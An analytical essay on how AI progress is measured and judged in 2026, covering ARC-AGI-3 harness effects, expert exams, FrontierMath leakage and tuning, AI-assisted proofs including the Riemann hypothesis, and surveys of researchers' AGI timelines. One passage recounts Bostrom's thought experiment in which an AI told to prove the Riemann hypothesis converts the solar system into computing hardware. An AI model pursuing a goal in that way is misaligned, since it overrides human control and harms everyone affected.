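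OpenAI thought the test's harness, the software connecting the model to the games, was holding its model back. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* contrasted ARC Prize's deliberately generic harness with the ones that commercial developers adapt to each model. ARC Prize kept its harness simple to expose models' weaknesses and make comparisons between models fairer.

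### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, shown here with the total cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

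| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $50,000 | 96.7%, $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,000 | 98.0%, $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,000 | 98.4%, $19,000 |
| High | 54.8%, $41,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,000 | 98.4%, $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,000 | 98.6%, $17,000 |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. Constantin also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol used the standard harness. OpenAI later revised five of the metrics it published at launch.

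The criticism of the comparison is right, but the title overstates it. The score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between the two models when both used the standard harness. According to ARC Prize, the adapter lets the model keep its train of thought, as people do when they play, but gives it no information about the games. The adapter is therefore arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, while the standard harness is arguably fairer for comparing it with other companies' models. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness too, and now publishes both kinds of score with labels.

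In the adapter run that scored 98.6%, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, and it reported that it had been wrong.

The replays give some idea of how Astra did it. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where the objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next. In a separate test, ARC Prize gave it tools for running code, and it wrote programs for each game. For the maze game, it started with a program for finding a path, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols. ARC Prize doesn't compare the results of that test with its human results, because the people had no such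 tools.

Newer models have changed the results only slightly. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without. The choice of harness can therefore change which model scores highest. The winning entry in the 2026 contest scored 72.56% on the games without access to any commercial model.

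### Had AGI arrived?

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Greg Brockman, who had welcomed reporters to the AGI era, said people might look back on this period as when AGI was created. "For me personally, I do think we're there", he added. Jensen Huang later said that AGI had arrived.

ARC Prize disagreed with both. It called Astra's result "a major milestone worth celebrating" and a step change in what leading models can do, but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games cover only a small part of that, because their rules are fixed and their goals are closed-ended.

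AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed over several decades, including Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine must do the jobs that people are paid to do. The society found evidence for several components of general intelligence, but many of the tests had never been tried on Astra. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. It also warned against crediting Astra with what other systems had done. For example, a more capable internal model produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and Astra formalised and checked it.

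The missing evidence matters most for OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026), in an article on Astra's two scores, notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks. Perfect play in unfamiliar games can't substitute for that result, particularly since Astra completed well under half of the office work in AutomationBench.

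In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the ARC result "great and impressive" but denied that it proved AGI. He considered Astra's symbolic models of the games a vindication, since he had argued for years that AI needed something like them, but said nobody yet knew how robust the ability was. His refusal to call Astra an AGI doesn't move the goalposts, because he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had already proposed ten quite different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

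Brockman's and Huang's claims could still be true under a weak enough definition of AGI. Neither man gave a definition, so the ARC result can't confirm or refute the claims. A forecaster can give Astra substantial credit for learning unfamiliar rules quickly without deciding whether the claims are true.

### Do the new versions move the goalposts?

ARC Prize didn't start writing new versions of ARC-AGI in response to AI's success on the old ones, though the timing looks suspicious because a new version has appeared or been in preparation each time AI mastered the last. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022, two years before o3 passed the first version, and work on the third version had begun by the time o3's scores came out. ARC-AGI-4 was under way by July 2026, when no model had reached 10% on the third. ARC Prize also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving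 AGI", and repeated this after Astra's result.

ARC Prize's descriptions of its tests have changed more than its criterion for AGI. Its 2024 announcement described the first version as the only test that measured general intelligence. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now describes the first two versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence". Chollet had used "fluid intelligence" in 2019, but "passive" points to a limitation that the 2024 announcement didn't mention. This is a mild form of retroactive devaluation, and ARC Prize could have avoided it by describing the test more modestly at the start.

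The contest's target also became harder before anybody had won the main prize. Winning it required scoring 85% on the first version under the contest's rules in 2024, and 85% on the second version in 2025. The harder target didn't change the definition of AGI.

The new versions pose another problem for forecasters, because each one puts AI back near zero:

| Version | Released | Early score | Later score | Time from release to later score |
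|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0%, GPT-3 | 87.5%, o3 | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3%, o3 | 91.25%, Chen's contest entry | 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5%, Opus 4.6 | 99.9%, Astra with the adapter | 5 months |

A forecaster who looked only at the newest version of ARC-AGI would have concluded in early 2025, and again in early 2026, that AI had made almost no progress. That conclusion ignores the versions already solved. The three versions together give a very different impression, since each lasted a much shorter time than the one before.

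The shrinking times somewhat overstate the acceleration. Large laboratories mostly ignored the first version before 2024, but they now advertise their ARC scores and presumably train with such puzzles in mind. The rows also compare different kinds of systems. Even so, the later versions were meant to be harder for AI, and it is difficult to explain why systems beat them so much sooner without real progress on unfamiliar problems of this kind.

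*OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July 2026 essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, anticipated how people might dismiss that progress. It raised the possibility that the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 would become "a footnote" once models had better memory or a greater capacity to understand unfamiliar games. Better memory did account for much of the difference between Astra's two scores. But the test was designed to measure the ability to understand unfamiliar games, so gaining that ability would be a success and not a reason to ignore the result.

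ARC-AGI-4 may bring a more important change. Chollet's criterion for AGI is that nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The fourth version, planned for early 2027, will test what its designers call the "invention gap", the ability to create new ideas rather than apply known ones. ARC Prize is also considering how to measure open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. The criterion will stay the same if ordinary people can do the new tasks. But if the tasks require inventions that most people couldn't make, ARC Prize will have replaced ordinary human ability with Hassabis's standard of the most gifted people, and a low score will be no reason to think that Legg's minimal AGI is still far away.

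## Expert exams and research mathematics

Unlike the ARC-AGI puzzles, which need no schooling, expert exams test what people learn through years of study. Their creators mostly made modest claims, so the larger hopes and the later disappointment came mainly from readers.

### Four exams

In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They wrote that a high score would require extensive world knowledge and problem-solving ability, and estimated that experts would score about 90%. By the time models reached that level, critics were pointing to leaked answers and to errors in the questions. The claim about what a high score requires has held up fairly well, since a model that scores 90% does know a great deal.

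GPQA followed in November 2023. David Rein and colleagues wanted science questions that people couldn't answer by searching the web. Specialists scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34% with unrestricted web access. The team built the benchmark to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so nobody should have expected a pass to mark the arrival of AGI. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and builds its own benchmarks, credited GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but called it "clearly saturated".

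Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, on subjects as narrow as the tendons of hummingbirds. The makers rejected any question that leading models could already answer, so the first scores were bound to be low, however capable the models were. The makers also warned that high accuracy alone wouldn't suggest AGI or an ability to do research independently.

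FrontierMath, which Epoch launched in November 2024, consists of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours. Epoch presented it as a way to measure progress towards expert-level mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the hardest problems, expected AI to be unable to solve them for at least several years. Epoch later added Tier 4, a harder set whose toughest problems take a specialist days.

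| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44%, GPT-3, 2020 | 86%, GPT-4, March 2023 |
| GPQA | 39%, GPT-4, November 2023 | 92% on the hardest subset, Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8%, o1, early 2025 | 65% with tools, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, original set | under 2%, all models, November 2024 | 87%, Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 13%, GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 98%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

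The later score for Humanity's Last Exam comes from AI Stats' tracker, *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the Fable score comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI announced the Astra score and declared Tier 4 saturated. The tier has 41 private problems, so Astra's score of 98% means it missed one.

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, discounted that exam while scores were still rising. They argue that the bar exam predicts whether a person will be a competent lawyer, but that for AI such a test "measures only performance on the test itself". When the top score reached 38% in January 2026, they concluded that models had only got better at the kinds of questions the exam contains. But those questions range from Biblical Hebrew to particle physics, so getting better at them takes a lot of knowledge.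 And if the exam measures only performance on the exam, a failing score is not evidence that AGI is far away, though the headline suggests it is.

### Why a high score can mean less than it seems

Leaked answers are the simplest problem with these benchmarks. FrontierMath looked especially vulnerable because OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build it and got access to many of the solutions. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, the two organisations kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced o3, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

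The results give little sign that this access helped. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the tier's 48 private problems and that Epoch held back the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, five of them from the held-back set. It therefore solved 25% of the held-back problems and 11% of the ones OpenAI had. The numbers are small, but a leak should have produced a higher rate on the problems OpenAI had. Anthropic had no such access, and its Fable 5 scored 88% on the revised tier.

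Tuning to the test is harder to rule out. Developers can train a model on thousands of problems that resemble a benchmark's without using any of its questions, and they can choose which model to enter. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" because the team used different models for different benchmarks.

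The need for easy grading also limits what these exams cover. In FrontierMath, the model submits a short program that returns the answer, often a single whole number, and the grader compares that answer with the correct one. Nobody checks the reasoning, so a model can get full marks for a pattern it noticed but couldn't prove. Most older reasoning benchmarks also use text-only questions with easily graded answers that an expert could work out in a few hours. Developers can use the same kind of automatic grading to train their models, so models probably improve fastest on these tasks. When Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked which step of the manual first used each one, the best models got about 40%.

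Faults in a test can also make AI look worse than it is. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so scores from before and after aren't directly comparable. But the correction explains only a little of the rise in scores. In early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, where 31 of the original 50 problems needed no change. Even if it earned all its points on those 31, its score on them would have been about 16%, still far below Fable's 88%.

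### Scores and economic effects

On a 2026 Epoch AI podcast, Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks there, says that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like GPQA's, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than there were when models were getting half of them right. He calls his earlier view naive. This is retroactive devaluation, and he has a good reason for it, because the actual economic effects are evidence about the test that he didn't have in 2020.

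Epoch's researchers attribute the gap partly to the history of benchmarking. When AI systems couldn't do useful work, researchers saw no point in testing them on it and built simple, cheap tests instead. Models then improved faster than the researchers expected and solved these tests before anyone had built realistic ones. Adamczewski also suspects that long, messy work may be inherently hard to turn into a benchmark at all.

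OpenAI tried to close the gap with GDPval, a test of professional work with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each taking a professional about a day. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* finds it the closest to saturation of three such tests, but notes that its tasks are self-contained. The model gets the documents it needs and produces a file, without having to consult colleagues or search disorganised records. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, GDPval covers 47.8% of the work activities in the economy, and all the benchmarks studied cover 56.5% between them, so a system could do very well on every one without being tested on the remaining 43.5%.

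Adamczewski says GDPval's makers hoped it would be a leading indicator of automation, and that so far it hasn't been. His colleague Greg Burnham thinks people were wrong to expect that. Burnham compares GDPval's tasks to fixing bugs, which AI has largely taken over without replacing software engineers. He would infer from a high score only that a system can do tasks like those in the test, and would base wider conclusions on other evidence.

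The podcast's main question is whether benchmarks are doomed. The host, Anson Ho, puts the pessimistic case that a test can now cost millions of dollars and last a year or two. Burnham replies that a saturated test has done its job, because people have learned what AI can do. Adamczewski designed his own benchmark, MirrorCode, to be very hard. A model must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. But before the benchmark was released, models could already rebuild a program with about 16,000 lines of code, a task he guesses would take an engineer several weeks.

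Burnham and Adamczewski also disagree about how much credit an old success deserves. Burnham considers Deep Blue a false sign that AGI was near, but defends the Winograd schemas because solving them showed that computers could use language flexibly. Adamczewski thinks that if AI had stopped improving there, it would have had little effect on the world. Burnham answers that even GPT-4's abilities would have taken years to spread through the economy. If so, weak economic effects partly reflect how slowly firms adopt AI, and a forecaster who treats them purely as evidence about ability will discount the benchmarks too much.

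### Problems nobody had solved

Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems uses unsolved mathematics problems so that models can't have memorised the answers. Epoch piloted it in January 2026 and launched it in full in July. The problems are ones that mathematicians care about and whose solutions a computer can check, and they are ranked from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough".

The mathematician Thomas Bloom, an editor of the problem set, says in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that solving all of it would mean AI had reached or passed the frontier of research in many areas "for a certain type of question". He adds that the format, which usually requires the solver to construct some object, may happen to suit AI. He also expects some problems to look easier in hindsight, as has often happened in mathematics.

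The benchmark's history includes a small, well-documented case of devaluation. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that a model solved a conjecture about hypergraphs that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. Brian had rated the problem "Moderately Interesting" before it was solved, and he planned to publish the solution. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* records that Epoch removed the problem on 31 July 2026 because "in hindsight" it wasn't notable enough. In March, Epoch had removed another problem with an AI solution after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable.

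Epoch AI could cite a rule for removing Brian's problem, which was seven years old. The lowest tier requires problems to be at least ten years old. But the problem was no older when Epoch accepted it, and Epoch wrote in its guidance that it would be "disappointing" to downgrade a problem after somebody solved it. The removal is fair if Epoch applied the same standard to the unsolved problems when it revised the list that day.

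Epoch has also made revisions that give AI more credit. In August it listed a problem about the Mathieu group M23 as solved by humans, although one of the solvers said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for results that probably wouldn't exist without AI, and suggested that analysts who need only two categories count these as AI solutions.

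By then, Adamczewski and Bloom had introduced a still harder test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. It consists of 68 of the 652 unsolved problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Astra solved two of them, or 3%, on a budget of $300 per problem. A forecaster who looked only at this latest test would see AI scoring near zero, as with the new versions of ARC-AGI. But the score can't show that AI falls short of human ability, because people hadn't solved any of the problems either when the test was made.

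### What AI proved in 2026

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. The conjecture claimed that any transformation built from polynomials can be undone if it meets a simple condition. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result followed in September, and in October the company released 706 significant results at once.

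On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a known estimate. Their proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs by the next day. Mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier.

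Alpöge's own contribution was probably substantial, though *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Hardly anyone expected the Riemann proof so soon. Williams notes that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. Dan Romik, another of the Open Problems editors, had correctly predicted at least one dramatic AI result within a year. But he had also expected AI's breakthrough proofs to stay fairly short and to consist mostly of counterexamples, and the Riemann proof is neither short nor a counterexample.

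### Is proving theorems like playing chess?

In his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg predicted that if machines took over much of what mathematicians know as research, "We'll reclassify that research as 'computation'" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). He meant this as reassurance, since mathematicians had always found new work beyond the reach of computers. In July 2026 Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, similarly said he expected AI to handle the technical details and mathematicians to "redefine what are technical details" as AI improved.

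The astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026), writing on 9 October in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, calls the new results an achievement but says that mathematics, like chess, follows formal rules and so "was always going to be susceptible" to machines. He denies that the results bring superintelligence any closer.

The comparison with chess is only half right. A computer can check whether a step is legal in both chess and Lean, but a mathematician can introduce any definition or object that might help, rather than choosing from a short list of moves. No program could work through all those options as Deep Blue did. It would need a way to suggest promising ideas, which makes AlphaGo the closer parallel. Unlike Deep Blue, Claude is also a general-purpose model that writes software and answers questions about law. The view that mathematics was always going to be easy for machines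 also doesn't explain why Tao and the superforecasters were so far off in their forecasts.

Frank makes a stronger argument when he says that the natural sciences depend on experiments, which no amount of reasoning can replace. Neuroskeptic (2026) develops this point in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*. Because Lean rejects every false step, a system can try a vast number of approaches and build only on those that work. Biology has no such checker. Neuroskeptic, a neuroscientist, accepts that the proof is creative and that physics may benefit soon, but doubts that proofs alone will do much for less exact sciences. This discount is reasonable because it is based on a specific condition that made the proof possible and that those sciences lack.

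Another response changes what counts as a proof. After the Riemann result, De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight they can share. William Thurston had argued in 1994 that mathematicians exist to help people understand mathematics, and *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, April 2026) opened with a line of his a month before the unit distance result. People who already held this view aren't changing their standard when they apply it to AI.

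Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Explaining an idea clearly is part of a mathematician's job, so a forecaster can keep it on the list of things AI has yet to do, but should still count finding the proof as progress.

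### Reactions that brought AGI closer

Eliezer Yudkowsky's response on the day of the announcement was the most alarmed. He wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the news to a private company announcing a stockpile of enriched uranium. A week later, the mathematician Kit Yates predicted in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that people would remember this as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Yates was writing about mathematics and didn't use this judgement to estimate a date for AGI.

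In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says that many of the smartest people he knows expect AI to start improving itself, and the known world to end, within 12 to 18 months. He is recounting a conversation from a couple of days before the proof was announced, so the proof can't have been the reason for their forecast.

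Jacob Tsimerman, another of the 2026 Fields medallists, announced in July that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He said he was confident that AI would "very shortly" be far better than people at what professional mathematicians now do.

Williams writes that the proof may be a sign that superintelligence is close, or that the ability behind it may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, in which case AI could settle the hardest problems and still struggle with tasks like planning a wedding. Astra's results fit the second possibility better, since it was near perfect on FrontierMath but much weaker in office work.

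### What people had said beforehand

Frank doesn't say in his essay whether he ever treated original mathematics as a sign of general intelligence. If he always put mathematics in the same class as chess, he is being consistent. Tsimerman says that people first claimed AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would do contest problems but never research. That is the pattern in the argument about timelines, but Tsimerman doesn't name anyone who made both claims.

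Yudkowsky's statement that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance also needs some qualification. The example Williams gives is from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI that has to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. Bostrom used the story to illustrate how a harmless goal could lead to disaster. His AI is superintelligent from the start, so the story doesn't imply that a system must be superintelligent to prove the hypothesis.

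Tao had explained in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they're fairly sure that a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. He didn't say that it would need general intelligence. But by his account, the proof couldn't be dismissed just because it turned out to combine known ideas from distant fields, since that is one of the two kinds of originality he described.

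Some people have also stated their views on the next step in advance. Several mathematicians told Understanding AI in July that AI wouldn't be good at building theories, meaning new definitions and frameworks. The same month, Epoch AI wrote that AI's best results had so far applied known techniques, and that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. The Riemann proof may already contain such a theory, but mathematicians will need months or years to find out.

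## Expert surveys of AI milestones and timelines

Surveys of AI researchers are better evidence of changing standards than remarks like Tsimerman's, because they record dated answers to fixed questions. Anyone can compare those answers with what later happened and with researchers' answers in later surveys.

The main series began with AI Impacts' 2016 survey of 352 researchers, which also included questions about fractional progress. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, and when it would be able to do everything people do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes two further rounds, with 738 researchers in summer 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. The wording hardly changed. The 2023 round recruited researchers from six conferences and journals instead of two conferences,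 but those from the added venues held similar opinions.

A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year. The broadest question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when machines working without help can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI is a demanding version of AGI, since a machine that only matched people wouldn't qualify.

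### How the 2016 dates turned out

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the researchers' median answers from 2016 with events up to 2023. He found that AI had reached six milestones earlier than predicted, such as writing simple programs, and had not reached six others by the predicted dates: phone banking, translating as well as a fluent amateur, folding laundry and three video-game tasks. He concluded that the researchers had judged the overall pace about right. His table suggests that he counted predictions that were off by about a year as correct.

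The tally could not include milestones that researchers had put decades away and AI hadn't yet reached. Some of those forecasts have since turned out to be far too late. The 2016 median forecast for AI proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals was 2066. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. That is about 40 years earlier than forecast, so the 2016 researchers look much less accurate now than they did in 2023.

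Grading the forecasts also involves judgement. In 2023, a lenient grader and a strict one could have disagreed about whether AI already translated as well as a fluent amateur. Each strict verdict makes the 2016 researchers look more optimistic, so a grader who tends to play down what machines have done will find less evidence that forecasters underestimate AI.

### Milestones that AI had already reached

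The 2022 survey repeated the 2016 tasks, including some that AI had already mastered. Alexander counted nine tasks that AI completed before the new median forecast and none that it completed on time or late. For eight of the nine, the researchers had put the chance of success that early below 10%. The table shows some of his results and adds the theorems.

| Task | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | When AI did it |
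|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

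In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion. In a survey three years later, the median researcher thought this was still five years off. Some respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something AI could already do, and so took the question to mean something harder. That wouldn't explain the similarly large errors on five other milestones, which researchers expected to take between four and ten years but ChatGPT reached when it came out a few months after the survey closed.

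These researchers undercounted AI's progress, but they didn't do it by devaluing that progress. They had to say when a machine would play poker at a certain level, and the answer doesn't depend on whether poker requires intelligence. A researcher could think poker trivial and still know that a program had won, but most of them probably didn't know. A shifting standard can't explain their answers about poker, though vague tasks leave more room for one. Once chatbots give passable answers to open questions, "good answers" may come to mean something better.

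Someone who hasn't heard that AI has mastered a task will count it among the things left to do and so overestimate the distance to AGI, the same mistake that devaluation leads to.

Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had never thought hard about these questions. He cites Platt's Law, the observation that people tend to predict transformative AI in about 30 years, regardless of the year they make the prediction. A researcher with no firm view may pick a number of years that sounds right, such as a few for an easy task and 50 for a very hard one, and give the same number six years later. If everyone did this, the predicted dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The median change was three years, halfway between that and everyone keeping their earlier dates.

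Forecasts for the hardest mathematical milestone show the same pattern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the survey paper, reports that in 2023 researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that a survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054, again nearly 30 years away. Less than two years later, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) listed the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis among those resolved with substantial help from AI.

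### One event, two dates

The surveys also asked the broadest question in a second form, about occupations. Respondents first estimated when machines would be able to do the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Finally, they estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people ("full automation of labour").

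| Survey | Even chance of HLMI (all tasks) | Even chance of full automation (all occupations) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates depend slightly on how analysts combine the answers. Other methods give 2056 or 2058 for HLMI in 2016.

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Yet the forecast dates for the two are never less than 69 years apart. This is a problem for the claim that a single bias makes researchers' timelines too long. Suppose the 2023 answer for HLMI, 24 years, is unbiased. If devaluation alone stretched it to the 93 years given for full automation, with the remaining distance held fixed, researchers would have to disregard about three-quarters of past progress when they think about occupations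 and none of it when they think about tasks. It's hard to see why their opinion of Deep Blue or ChatGPT would change so much between the two questions.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the difference. They suggest that respondents may take occupations to include physical work in a way that tasks don't, or may estimate when firms will adopt the machines, although the question asks only about feasibility. The question is easy to misread in this second way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also describes full automation in this survey as requiring economic deployment.

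The preliminary questions may also matter, because they make respondents think about the jobs that will be hardest for machines without reminding them of what machines can already do. The order of the questions could therefore produce the uneven attention that is attributed to devaluation in the argument about timelines. Respondents also weren't especially good at picking the hardest jobs. In 2023 they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, one of the areas where AI has since advanced fastest.

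Smaller changes in wording also have large effects. Half the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive by certain years. In 2023, the first method put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the answers about tasks and occupations and got a median of 2073. He found that the HLMI date had been reported far more widely than the later date from the occupations question. He also found that researchers disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates for the chance of full automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%.

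Comparing answers to the same question over time avoids most of these problems. The forecast date for HLMI moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, it moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Researchers who discounted each AI success after it happened wouldn't have changed their forecasts like this. The respondents' estimates of fractional progress don't show such discounting either, since in 2023 they implied human-level performance in 19 years, slightly sooner than the respondents predicted when asked directly.

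The dates for individual tasks changed much less, by an average of one year. Perhaps ChatGPT changed researchers' sense of how fast the whole field was moving without making them reconsider each task. If so, researchers don't estimate the date of AGI by counting the milestones passed and those left, and crediting AI with a particular milestone, rightly or wrongly, would have little effect on their estimate.

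### The same people, asked again

A survey's average can change because different people answered it, so repeated answers from the same people are more useful. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) compares the 2016 and 2019 answers of 49 researchers who responded in both years. Their combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, which increased its estimated distance from 46 years to 57.

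Over the same period, AlphaZero mastered three board games and the first large language models appeared. Researchers in the 2019 survey also expected machines to manage several tasks sooner than researchers had in 2016. Their date for a machine-written bestseller, for example, was 2034 instead of 2059. Machines were getting closer to individual goals while the 49 researchers thought human-level AI was getting further away, as the argument about timelines predicts.

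However, the change wasn't statistically significant, and with so few people it could easily be due to chance. The survey also doesn't show why anyone changed their answer. Some of the 49 may have discounted recent successes, while others may have learned about obstacles they hadn't considered in 2016.

Zhang and colleagues asked the researchers they contacted for the first time about an easier standard, which required machines only to outperform the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. These researchers gave a date of 2060, compared with 2058 for the stricter standard in 2016. An easier goal should have an earlier date, so either researchers had become more pessimistic or they paid little attention to the definition. Wording had large effects elsewhere, but that doesn't settle which explanation is right, because people can be sensitive to how a question sounds without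 thinking through what it requires.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that 264 AI experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

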